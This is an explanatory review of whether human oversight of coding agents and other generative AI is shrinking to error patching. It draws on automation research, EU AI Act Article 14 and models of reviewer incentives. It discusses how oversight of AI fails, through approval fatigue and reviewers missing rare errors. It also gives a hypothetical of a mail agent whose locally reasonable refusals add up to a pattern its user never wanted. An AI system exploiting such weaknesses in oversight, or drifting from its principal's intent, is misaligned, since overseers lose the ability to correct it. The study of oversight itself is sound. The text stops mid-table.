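# Does human oversight of capable generative systems degrade into error patching?

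## What the question asks and what counts as meaningful oversight

Human oversight of an AI system is supervision by at least one person, usually with the authority to change how the system runs or undo what it does. Laws, company policies and ethical guidelines rely on it as a safeguard against harm. Generative AI, which produces material such as text, code and images on request, has changed what oversight involves. Early coding assistants offered a programmer a few lines at a time to accept or reject. A programmer can now hand a whole task to an agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running commands or editing files, and look at the result afterwards.

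The worry is that as these systems improve, people will stop deciding what the systems should do and only repair what they get wrong. Error patching is human input that only finds and repairs defects in a system's output, without setting or revising the system's goals. Goal setting means deciding what the system should do, within what limits, and what counts as finished.

### One session, four kinds of input

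Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on tasks of their own choosing. One of them, with six years' experience, used Anthropic's agent Claude Code to add a dashboard and delete features to a piece of software. A similar session, with invented details, might begin with the developer writing that users should be able to delete their records and see totals on a dashboard. The agent proposes to change the database, add two pages and write some tests. The developer removes one page from the plan, asks for a test that covers an empty account, and tells the agent to go ahead. Partway through, the agent stops to ask permission to alter the database, and later to install a package. The developer says yes both times. At the end the developer opens the dashboard, deletes a record and sees that the total has not changed.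 The developer reports this and the agent fixes it.

The developer sets a goal by requesting the feature and shapes the plan by editing the proposal. The two yeses are approvals, each answering a permission prompt (a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it). The complaint about the total is a correction. If the developer's part shrank to that correction alone, the session would be a case of error patching.

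Repairing an error and deciding on a goal are harder to tell apart than the example suggests. Suppose the agent had made deletion permanent, while the developer had always assumed that users could recover a record for a month. The developer's objection would look like a correction, but it would be the first statement of that goal. Such unstated goals seem to be common. The developer with the dashboard told Park and colleagues that a plan never holds all of the intent, and that with an agent "some things get compressed, or it fills them in by guessing". Another participant said of follow-up prompts: "Most of the time, it's because I didn't communicate something." So anyone who counts corrections has to separate repairs from late decisions about the goal, and the wording of a message often won't show which it is.

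Approvals are ambiguous in the same way, so an approved plan is weak evidence that a person chose it. Pressing "accept" on an unread plan hardly counts as a decision in the way that striking out a page does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also cites research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

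### The supervisor's job

The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed a vocabulary for this kind of work long before coding agents, with aircraft autopilots and industrial robots in mind. He called it supervisory control and gave the person five functions while a machine carries out the task. The supervisor plans by settling the goal, constraints and general approach; teaches by turning the plan into instructions the machine can execute; monitors the machine as it runs; intervenes when it goes wrong; and afterwards learns from what happened. Two loops connect these functions. After an intervention, the supervisor can return to teaching with revised instructions during the same task. Once the task is over, the supervisor uses what they learned in the next plan.

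In Sheridan's terms, the worry is that the person loses the planning and teaching roles but still monitors and intervenes. Some teaching remains, since telling an agent that a total fails to update is a kind of instruction. But if the person no longer makes the next plan, they have no way to apply what they learned from the task.

Coding agents alter Sheridan's scheme somewhat. Park and colleagues asked participants to draw their own workflows, and in the resulting framework the initial teaching had merged into planning, because a plan in ordinary language already serves as the instruction. One participant said that "the planning itself was the teaching". Teaching remained a separate stage only as follow-up prompting after something had gone wrong. Monitoring had also split into watching, reviewing the finished work, and waiting, which one participant spent on YouTube. The researchers had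 shown everyone Sheridan's scheme before the drawing began, so it is unsurprising that its outline survived. The merger is more significant, because a person who leaves the plan to the agent gives up both of Sheridan's opening functions at once.

Reducing oversight to error patching would leave people with the part of the job they do worst. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out that monitoring is the function people find hardest to keep up, because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. Close monitoring also defeats the purpose of an agent, which is to work without somebody watching every step. They conclude that supervision has to happen mainly before and after the run. Error patching would instead move supervision away from the stage before the run.

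In research on creative work with AI, *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025) reviewed 134 papers and drew a similar distinction between agency, the intentional directing of outcomes toward goals, and control, the concrete means of carrying out intentions. A writer who can edit every sentence of a machine's draft has a great deal of control but may have had very little agency over what the piece is about.

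### Three claims

"Oversight is degrading into error patching" runs together three claims, and evidence for one of them often does nothing for the others.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Composition: a growing share of human input is correction | On comparable tasks, repairs take up more of people's input as systems improve, and goals and plans take up less | People keep or enlarge their part in goals and plans, or corrections shrink faster than everything else |
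| Detection: people get worse at catching the errors that remain | With a known number of errors present, reviewers catch a smaller fraction as the system grows more reliable or as they use it longer | The fraction they catch holds steady or rises |
| Adequacy: correction alone is not meaningful oversight | Serious harm gets past people who repair every defect they can see, and goal setting would have prevented it | People who only correct prevent as much harm as people who also set goals |

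If a team spent nearly all its time on corrections and was excellent at them, the claim about composition would be true and the claim about detection would be false. The reverse would be true if people still set every goal but missed more and more of the faults in the result.

Composition is harder to measure than it sounds, because the result depends on what is counted. If a developer writes an 800-word specification and then sends eight one-line fixes, eight of the nine messages are corrections, but most of the words, and probably most of the thought, went into the goal. A log of messages would also miss goals recorded elsewhere. Some of the developers whom Park and colleagues studied kept files of standing instructions that the agent consults at the start of every task. Finally, if errors become rare, corrections may decline along with other kinds of input and leave a person who mostly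 approves, which is also poor oversight but a different problem from error patching.

There is some evidence that goal setting persists. Park and colleagues also read online discussions among developers who use coding agents and, in a first batch of 30 threads, marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Reviewing was the most common topic, with 366 passages, while 204 concerned planning, 127 follow-up instructions and 40 fixes by hand. Many developers said they put more effort into the plan so that they would have less to correct later. However, these numbers measure only what developers discussed, and the researchers had picked the threads richest in discussion of supervision, mostly from forums devoted to two particular agents. The numbers show that keen users still plan, but not how a typical user's input is divided among these activities.

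*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, the standard psychological model for picking out rare events from a background. The model uses the hit rate H, the fraction of real errors that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate F, the fraction of sound outputs that the reviewer flags by mistake. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and a reviewer catches 80. A better version makes 10 errors and the reviewer catches 5. The hit rate has dropped from 80% to 50%, so the detection claim is true of this reviewer, but the number of missed errors has also fallen, from 20 to 5. Whether the lower hit rate matters depends on how serious those five errors are.

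The drop also doesn't have to mean that the reviewer has lost skill. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell good from bad as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the proportion of bad outputs flagged, F is the proportion of sound outputs wrongly flagged, and z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. If F was 10% before and 1.7% after, d′ is about 2.1 both times. The reviewer can still tell good from bad equally well but has become less willing to flag outputs, which is a reasonable response to a system that seldom errs. A fall in d′ would be a loss of ability, which one would expect if, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983, automation erodes the operator's skills. Either change lowers the hit rate, but they require different remedies.

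This arithmetic requires knowing how many errors there were to begin with. If users raise fewer objections, they may have grown lax or the agent may have improved. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to find out which, and experiments with planted errors are the best test of detection for the same reason.

Unlike the other two, the question of adequacy depends partly on how "meaningful oversight" is defined. If the term simply meant setting goals, error patching would automatically fail and there would be nothing to investigate, so the standard for adequacy has to come from something other than the definition.

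### What makes oversight meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had worked out exactly what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but decides nothing. They propose two necessary conditions instead.

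Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system meets this condition if it would have changed its behavior appropriately had the reasons or facts been different. Their clearest example of failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It got the answers right, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

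Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and who can also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. If programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

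Error patching does poorly on tracking. A reviewer who checks only the wolf classifier's labels has nothing to patch as long as the labels are correct. Similarly, if the developer never tries to recover a record, the agent's guess at permanent deletion goes uncorrected, whatever the developer's reasons were. Corrections make a system respond to a person's reasons only where the person happens to notice a conflict.

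Baum and colleagues extend this to long runs of actions. They distinguish proximal reasons, which bear on a single act, from distal reasons, which are the wider plans, values and duties behind it. They imagine a research leader whose agent handles her mail and has a decent local reason for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would be appalled if she saw this pattern, but reviewing the refusals one at a time would not reveal it. Baum and colleagues conclude that reacting to an agent's actions cannot set the distal reasons for judging its overall conduct, and that these must be in place before the agent acts. The example is a thought experiment and leaves open how often real agents drift like this. Correction also has a larger role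 in their scheme than this conclusion suggests, because the leader inspects the week's record and then rewrites the agent's instructions, and she is setting a goal if she adds a standing rule about students.

Two features of the theory weaken this verdict. The reasons a system tracks can come from designers, legislators or an employer rather than the person at the screen. And a person who set sound terms in advance can keep control without intervening later. A reviewer who only repairs defects may therefore be part of an arrangement that is, as a whole, under meaningful control. This defence works only if somebody set the goals. In the session with the delete feature, only the developer could do that, because Anthropic could hardly know how long the developer's users should be able to recover a record.

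Someone who patches errors is more likely to meet the responsibility requirement of tracing than the understanding requirement. People who sign off on work generally know that they will answer for it, but repairing a symptom takes much less knowledge of a system than judging what it might do next.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, apply the standard to the individual overseer. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions, and they regard all four as matters of degree.

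Causal power means being able to make a real difference to the risk. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that doesn't work. Someone who patches errors has this power while the output can still be changed, as with a draft or a page of code before release, but has much less once an agent has sent the email or wiped the records.

Knowledge of the situation is harder. The overseer has to know what the system is doing, which risks are present and which intervention would help. An error is a departure from some standard, and a person who took no part in setting the goal may not know the standard well enough to notice the departure. They may miss output that works but isn't what anyone wanted, though they can still catch errors that are visible without knowing the goal. A proofreader can find spelling mistakes in a book without knowing why the author wrote it, and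 anyone can see that a test has failed.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the job. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal mind wanders. Someone who patches errors meets this condition only if they can stay attentive enough to detect them. If good systems make review so dull that nobody can, the person fails the condition however willing they are.

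Whether an overseer has fitting intentions depends mostly on their role. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to find the best candidates and also guard against unfair selection, two duties that can conflict. Mitchell and colleagues see the same conflict in everyday use of agents, where the person who wants the task done is also responsible for stopping it if necessary. Setting one's own goals doesn't remove the conflict and may well make it worse.

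Together, the two accounts support a working definition of meaningful oversight as oversight by someone who understands enough, has the power to change the outcome, and uses both. This definition doesn't mention goals, so error patching can meet it. Error patching does so most easily when the standard of correctness is explicit, the damage is reversible, and somebody else has set the goals carefully. It doesn't meet the definition when the overseer was the only person who could have said what the work was for.

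### What European law asks

The best-known legal version of the requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, so most sessions with a coding agent fall outside it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

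The article lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances. They should understand the system's capacities and limits, and be able to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance and interpret its output correctly. They should also be able to decide not to use the system in a given case, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. They should remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

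Sterz and colleagues match the list to their own conditions. Understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access, and overriding and stopping correspond to causal power and self-control. The list has little that corresponds directly to their condition of fitting intentions. They think the item on automation bias is out of place because it singles out one psychological hazard among many. It is also a modest requirement, since a person can understand a bias and still have it.

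These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk as part of regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

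An arrangement in which people only repair defects could probably satisfy the wording of Article 14. Overriding, reversing and stopping are all ways of reacting to what a system has done, and no item on the article's list requires the overseer to set or revise a goal. Baum and colleagues argue that fixing the terms in advance is arguably in line with the article too, so the text seems to allow either approach without requiring both. The word "effectively" is harder for error patching to satisfy, because an overseer who has the stop button and the training but in practice lets most serious faults through does little to reduce risk, which is the stated aim. The Act does not specify how many faults are too many, and Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to settle what "effective" means.

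## Why better automation could leave people only the errors

The idea that automation leaves people with the errors is much older than generative AI. Bainbridge (1983) described it in *Ironies of Automation*, which covered industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where a control system handled normal operation and a human operator stood by for anything unusual. She argued that a more advanced control system may make the operator's role both more important and harder.

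### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them from the system, but can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks" because nobody chose them to suit human abilities. In the plants she had in mind, the operator still had to monitor the automatic system and take over if it failed.

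Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas a novice's output swings around the target. After a long time only watching, an experienced operator may handle the process like a novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also loses track of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time.

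Emergencies are also the hardest cases. If the operator has to step in, something has probably gone wrong, and the usual actions may not work. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is likely to have neither.

Bainbridge thought that monitoring was no easier. She cited vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

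The paper is a short theoretical argument that draws on other people's experiments, and psychologists later tested parts of it in the laboratory. It mainly supports the detection claim and has less bearing on composition, since plant operators probably had little say over the plant's goals even before automation. The first step of its argument, that people keep the tasks designers can't specify, applies more generally. In a plant, those tasks involved handling abnormal conditions. With a generative system, they could be fixing errors, but they could also be setting goals, and much of the disagreement about people's future role depends on which it is.

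Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a similar mechanism in office work, called the "Missing Junior Loop". When firms automate the routine tasks on which beginners used to learn, fewer people will later be able to check the machines.

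### From producing to evaluating

In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to tools that write text and code. They compared three decades of research on automation with user studies of generative tools, mostly programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot, and found that the user's work had moved from producing output to evaluating it. Some programmers said using Copilot felt like proofreading. One said they had trouble seeing the errors because they understood generated code less well than code they would have written themselves.

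The review explains this as a loss of situational awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is in front of them, what it means and what will happen next. People gain this awareness as they write a function, but have to build it by reading when a tool writes the function for them. The volume of output makes that harder. Programmers faced with many suggestions at once looked for familiar keywords and structures instead of reading them through. Simkute and colleagues add that the tools help most with easy tasks, so users still have to do the difficult ones and must also evaluate the tool's output.

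They describe the shift as relative, because writing a prompt is still a kind of production. The effects on goals in these studies are mixed. Copilot's long suggestions led some programmers to write code before they had worked out an overall design. Designers using a different tool complained that they had to specify everything in advance, when they would normally have worked it out step by step.

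Much of the trouble in these studies arose because the tools were often wrong. A better model should reduce that trouble, but it may worsen the problem Bainbridge described, in which operators struggled because their systems rarely failed. The review is therefore good evidence that people's work shifted toward evaluation when the tools arrived, but weak evidence about what happens as the tools improve.

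Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers train systems on people's approvals, so if tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may produce systems that are even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened. They also consider the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation.

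### When checking stops paying

Even people with perfect attention and undiminished skill might check less as faults become rarer. The gain from checking one more output is roughly the chance that it contains a fault, times the chance of finding the fault, times the harm avoided. As faults become rarer, this gain shrinks but the check takes just as long, so at some point checking isn't worth the time.

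*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a simple model to work out how common faults must be for checking to be worth the time. In the main example, a fault in a draft takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. Finding and repairing it therefore saves 590 minutes, before subtracting the search time. A minute of searching has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that is there, so if q is the share of drafts with a fault, the first minute of checking saves about 590q/5 minutes on average. This is more than the minute spent only if q is above about 0.85%.

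Above this threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the fault rate. When 10% of drafts are faulty, a reviewer who knows this should check each one for about 12 minutes and will catch about 92% of the faults. At 1%, the best time is about 50 seconds and the reviewer catches about 15%. At 0.5%, the best time is zero. At fault rates of both 10% and 1%, about 0.85% of drafts get through with faults, which is why Lijo writes that "a better model makes the work faster, not cleaner." The detection claim therefore holds even for a reviewer who spends the best amount of time checking.

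Such a reviewer differs from a complacent one. Automation complacency means checking a usually reliable system less than its real error rate warrants. In Lijo's model, if a reviewer believes that faults are ten times rarer than they are, and the true rate is above about 8.5%, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed faults are counted. It's also hard to know when it is safe to stop checking. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 0.85%, someone has to check 352 drafts and find no faults.

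The model assumes that the reviewer counts all 600 minutes, even if other people will bear them. If the reviewer counts only 60, the threshold rises to 10%, and the reviewer stops checking a system that is wrong one time in ten. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly calls shallow review "the rational response" when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who intends to be careful.

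An employer could pay for more careful oversight, but this becomes more expensive as the system improves. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A company may therefore reasonably accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

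Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. Suppose an employer can see only whether the final output is correct. If the AI gets one output in ten wrong, a reviewer's effort can affect only that one. If it gets one in 200 wrong, effort matters a twentieth as often, so a bonus for correct output has to be about twenty times as large to motivate the same care. When pay rises in proportion to correct outputs, the expected payment needed grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate payments based on accuracy can slow this growth but not stop it. Rewarding people for catching planted errors avoids the problem, although Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system with an artificially raised failure rate.

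The proof assumes reviewers who care only about pay and effort. Many professionals care about more than that, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that conscientious people run out of time too. *Queue & AI* (2026) models AI drafts waiting for human review, where each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. Reviewers with little attention to spare become more selective, but they examine more drafts when errors are more serious. This suggests that reviewers will narrow their checks to whatever looks risky before they stop checking altogether.

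### Fewer errors per action, more errors per day

A worked example shows how a system can improve while the number of missed errors rises. The number of actions, the fault rates, the shares of faults caught and the 30 seconds per review are illustrative assumptions.

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 100 | 10,000 |
| Faulty actions | 10% (10) | 0.5% (50) |
| Faults the reviewer catches | 70% (7) | 14% (7) |
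| Faults missed per day | 3 | 43 |
| Faults missed per 100 actions | 3 | 0.43 |
| Time to review everything | 50 minutes | 83 hours |

Each action is now about seven times less likely to contain a missed error, but the number of missed errors per day has risen about fourteenfold. If the reviewer still caught 70% of errors, 15 a day would get through, 12 more than before. The lower catch rate adds another 28. To keep the daily total at 3, the reviewer would have to catch 94% of errors.

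Which figure matters more depends on the kind of harm. If the actions are refunds to a hundred times as many customers, 43 mistakes may be a good result. If any missed fault could wipe a shared database, the daily total matters more.

Reviewing everything would take more than ten people working eight-hour days. Even a catch rate of 14% is optimistic for one person. A reviewer who picked actions at random and caught 70% of the faults in them would need almost 17 hours to check the required 2,000 actions, so one person could reach 14% only by choosing actions that were more likely to contain faults. Such volumes are plausible. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) relays the company's estimate that one of its engineers or researchers would need 424 hours to read everything their agents write in a week.

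A second AI could read the output instead, but the person accountable for the result would then have to judge the second AI's work. Catalini and colleagues warn that the second AI may miss the same errors as the first, which would give false confidence.

The example also assumes that a fault is visible in the action that contains it, but a mistaken goal produces no such faults. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. An inspector could have checked every bottle for cracks without missing one, and the owner would still have been ruined, because the bottles were what the program called for. To catch the mistake, someone had to look at the warehouse or ask how many bottles the factory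 could sell. Similarly, if someone gives an agent the wrong goal and it carries out 10,000 actions correctly, a reviewer who compares each action with that goal will find no errors to patch.

### The theory that people move up

Supporters of the opposing theory agree that people will do less of the execution, but think they will spend the time deciding what to execute. Their favourite precedent is the compiler, a program that translates code written in a high-level language into instructions a processor can run. Programmers once wrote those instructions themselves. After compilers became dependable, most programmers stopped reading the instructions, and their work shifted to writing larger programs rather than to patching compiler errors.

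Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, took the analogy literally. Compiler writers regard it as a milestone when a compiler can compile itself. Monperrus gave Claude Code a 926-word specification of a coding agent and asked it to write the program. The resulting agent then received the same specification and wrote a working version of itself. Both versions met the specification when checked manually. Monperrus concludes that people should review the specification and treat the code as something they can regenerate at any time. A person can read 926 words in under five minutes, which would largely remove the reading problem in the worked example. People would also be reviewing the part where a mistake does most damage, since an error in the specification passes into every program generated from it.

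Larger projects have started to work this way. Monperrus cites a team of three to seven engineers who used OpenAI's Codex to build a million lines of code in five months. They wrote none of it by hand and treated their documentation as the reference. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) goes further and questions whether code still needs to be readable by people. Developers would maintain requirements, tests and constraints, and let the agent generate whatever runs best. The paper outlines experiments to test this idea but does not run them.

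*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) makes a related argument about the value of judgement. In its model, a worker improves a product in rounds. In each round the worker spots a possible improvement with probability γ and makes it for a net gain of M, stopping when no opportunity turns up. The expected value is γM/(1 − γ). If M is 1, a worker with γ = 0.5 produces a value of 1 and a worker with γ = 0.8 produces 4. If a tool makes each improvement easier and raises M to 2, the values become 2 and 8, and the gap between the workers doubles from 3 to 6. The tool makes skill at carrying out improvements less important and skill at noticing what is worth doing more valuable, which gives people a reason to put their effort into noticing.

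There are precedents outside software. In *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, Crowston and Bolici cite Shoshana Zuboff's study of a paper mill where operators controlled more of the process after automation and took over some of their managers' functions. They also describe a trial with 40 sales agents in which an AI made the opening calls and screened out uninterested people. The agents spent their time on the conversations that needed skill, and nobody had to edit the AI's work. Bainbridge herself mentions an experiment in which pilots in an aircraft emergency reported planning more deeply with an autopilot, probably because it freed them to think, but reported planning less in abnormal weather.

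Fewer defects per action should also make patching a smaller share of human input, if people keep setting goals in proportion to the number of actions. In the worked example, the reviewer makes seven corrections a day in both periods, but there are a hundred times as many actions in the second. If a person still set one goal for every 100 actions, they would go from setting one goal a day to setting a hundred. Corrections would then fall from 88% to 7% of all goals and corrections.

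The compiler analogy is imperfect because ordinary English, unlike a programming language, doesn't fix what each statement means. An agent has to fill in whatever the request leaves open. *Djinnlang* (2026) presents an experimental language designed to remove this ambiguity. The programmer writes only specifications, and the system requires a proof that each one is unambiguous before a model generates the code. The model then has no freedom over what the program does, so nobody needs to read its code. The method works but is expensive, and it can't check whether an unambiguous specification, such as one for making as many bottles as possible, asks for the right thing.

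Most people who use coding agents don't prove anything of this kind, and people who can specify at a higher level may not do so. *Intent Formalization* (2026) observes that plausible code can depart from the user's intent without any visible sign, and that developers who describe what they want and let the AI handle the rest have often become passive consumers of the result.

It's also unclear how long people will keep doing the higher-level work. In Monperrus's experiment, a language model wrote the 926-word specification. Agrawal and colleagues assume in their basic model that the tool doesn't change a person's ability to spot opportunities, though they recognise that generative AI supplies some judgement as well. Unlike compilers, which never proposed features, a system that drafts goals and plans could leave a person approving those too. The theory needs to explain why people would keep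 this work once a machine can do it tolerably well. One possible reason is that only they know what they want, as with the developer in the earlier example who had to decide how long deleted records should be recoverable.

### What to expect as systems improve

Both theories predict that as systems become more capable, people will do less of the execution and make fewer corrections per action. Evidence of either trend therefore doesn't help to choose between the theories.

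The two accounts make different predictions about goals and plans. If people are moving up to higher-level work, specifications and plans should take a growing share of their effort, and the remaining corrections should increasingly concern what the person wanted. If people are being left with the errors, they should accept more of the system's own plans, and their role in setting goals should shrink faster than their role in repairs. The comparison depends heavily on how many actions each goal covers. If one goal covered all 10,000 actions in the worked example, there would still be seven corrections per goal, as there were at the start.

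The incentive argument fits the composition claim less well than it seems to. In Lijo's example, a reviewer catches about nine faults per 100 drafts when 10% are faulty, but only about 0.15 when 1% are. Corrections therefore become sixty times rarer when faults become ten times rarer. A reviewer who responds to these incentives ends up correcting very little and letting most drafts through, so error patching might be a stage on the way to simple approval.

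Bainbridge's argument and the incentive argument both predict that people will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, but for different reasons, which an experiment can separate. If people check less because it isn't worth the effort, they should do better as soon as the stakes rise or someone tells them the true error rate. If they have lost the skill, they will miss errors even when they try hard, and d′, which measures how well they can tell good output from bad, will be lower. The theory that people move up from checking the execution to checking the specification can hold even if the catch rate falls, but it requires that serious failures come mostly from the specification and seldom from the execution.

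People could also move to higher-level work and miss more errors at the same time. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to adopt a "sandwich" in which people define the intent, machines do the work, and a shrinking group of overstretched people vouches for the result. Whether a better system improves the work depends partly on how capable those people believe it is. In Qi and Wang's model (*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026), people who accurately judge an AI's ability put less effort into each project and complete more projects, and total performance rises as the AI improves. If they overrate the AI, they cut their effort too much, and over some range a more capable AI makes the combined performance worse.

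## Experiments on people monitoring automation before generative AI

Bainbridge relied on vigilance research, in which people typically watch a display for a rare signal and do nothing else. A pilot or plant operator usually has other work to do. From the early 1990s, psychologists designed experiments that included such work. They gave people a simulated system to run and automated part of the job imperfectly, so that the operator sometimes had to step in.

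### Steady and changing automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people worked on a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while a computer monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions the computer missed. The computer's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

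After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently regardless of how reliability varied. They were therefore able to check the automation, but did so much less when they had other work and its reliability stayed constant.

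The experiment is better evidence that people stop checking predictable systems than that they stop checking good ones. It compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability changed, and the constant condition included automation that was consistently poor. An AI model that behaves much the same from one day to the next would count as predictable, whether or not it was good.

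In 1996 Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested how well people monitor automation that rarely fails by giving each participant a single failure to catch during a session. When people had several tasks to do at once, they were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session. The design is realistic because no earlier failure had put participants on guard. But each person provides only one hit or miss, so the experiment can show how a group performs but very little about any individual.

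### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied how people cope when automation fails. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, to help with it. They varied how much of the deciding the person did, then made the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People who had kept some control over the decisions lost less awareness than people who had left them all to the program.

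Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who watches a program choose a route may remember only the result, not the reasons they would know if they had worked it out themselves. Unlike complacency, passive processing can affect people who look at everything. It may explain why the programmer in Simkute and colleagues' review had trouble seeing errors in generated code.

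Participants in this experiment lost time. A slow decision can be fatal in a cockpit, but it matters far less to someone reviewing a report that isn't due for days.

### Why practice and expertise didn't solve the problem

In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, which includes missing a problem because the system did not flag it. They found that both affect experts as well as novices. Practice did not remove complacency. Training and instructions did not reliably prevent automation bias, and neither did working in a team.

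Their explanation centres on attention. People with several tasks look less at whatever has given them no trouble. Ordinary practice does little to change this, since each uneventful hour gives them more reason to look elsewhere. Expertise doesn't help much either, because a pilot who isn't looking at an instrument can't recognise a fault on it. The review also discusses people who looked at information that contradicted the automation but followed the automation anyway, apparently because they had not really taken the information in.

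In 2008 Manzey, Elin Bahner and Anke-Dorothea Hüper found that training did help when it let people experience failures of an automated aid before the main experiment. These trainees later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though the training reduced complacency without eliminating it. This fits the explanation based on attention, because seeing an aid fail gives people a reason to check it that practice with a working aid does not.

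### Where the losses appear between information and action

Automation researchers commonly divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might flag an abnormal symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the pump that delivers the drug. The degree of automation is higher if the machine handles later stages or does more within a stage.

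In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Manzey and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, calculated Kendall's τ from the ranks, and averaged it across experiments. Kendall's τ is a rank correlation that is 1 if a measure rises with every step up in automation and −1 if it falls with every step.

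| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
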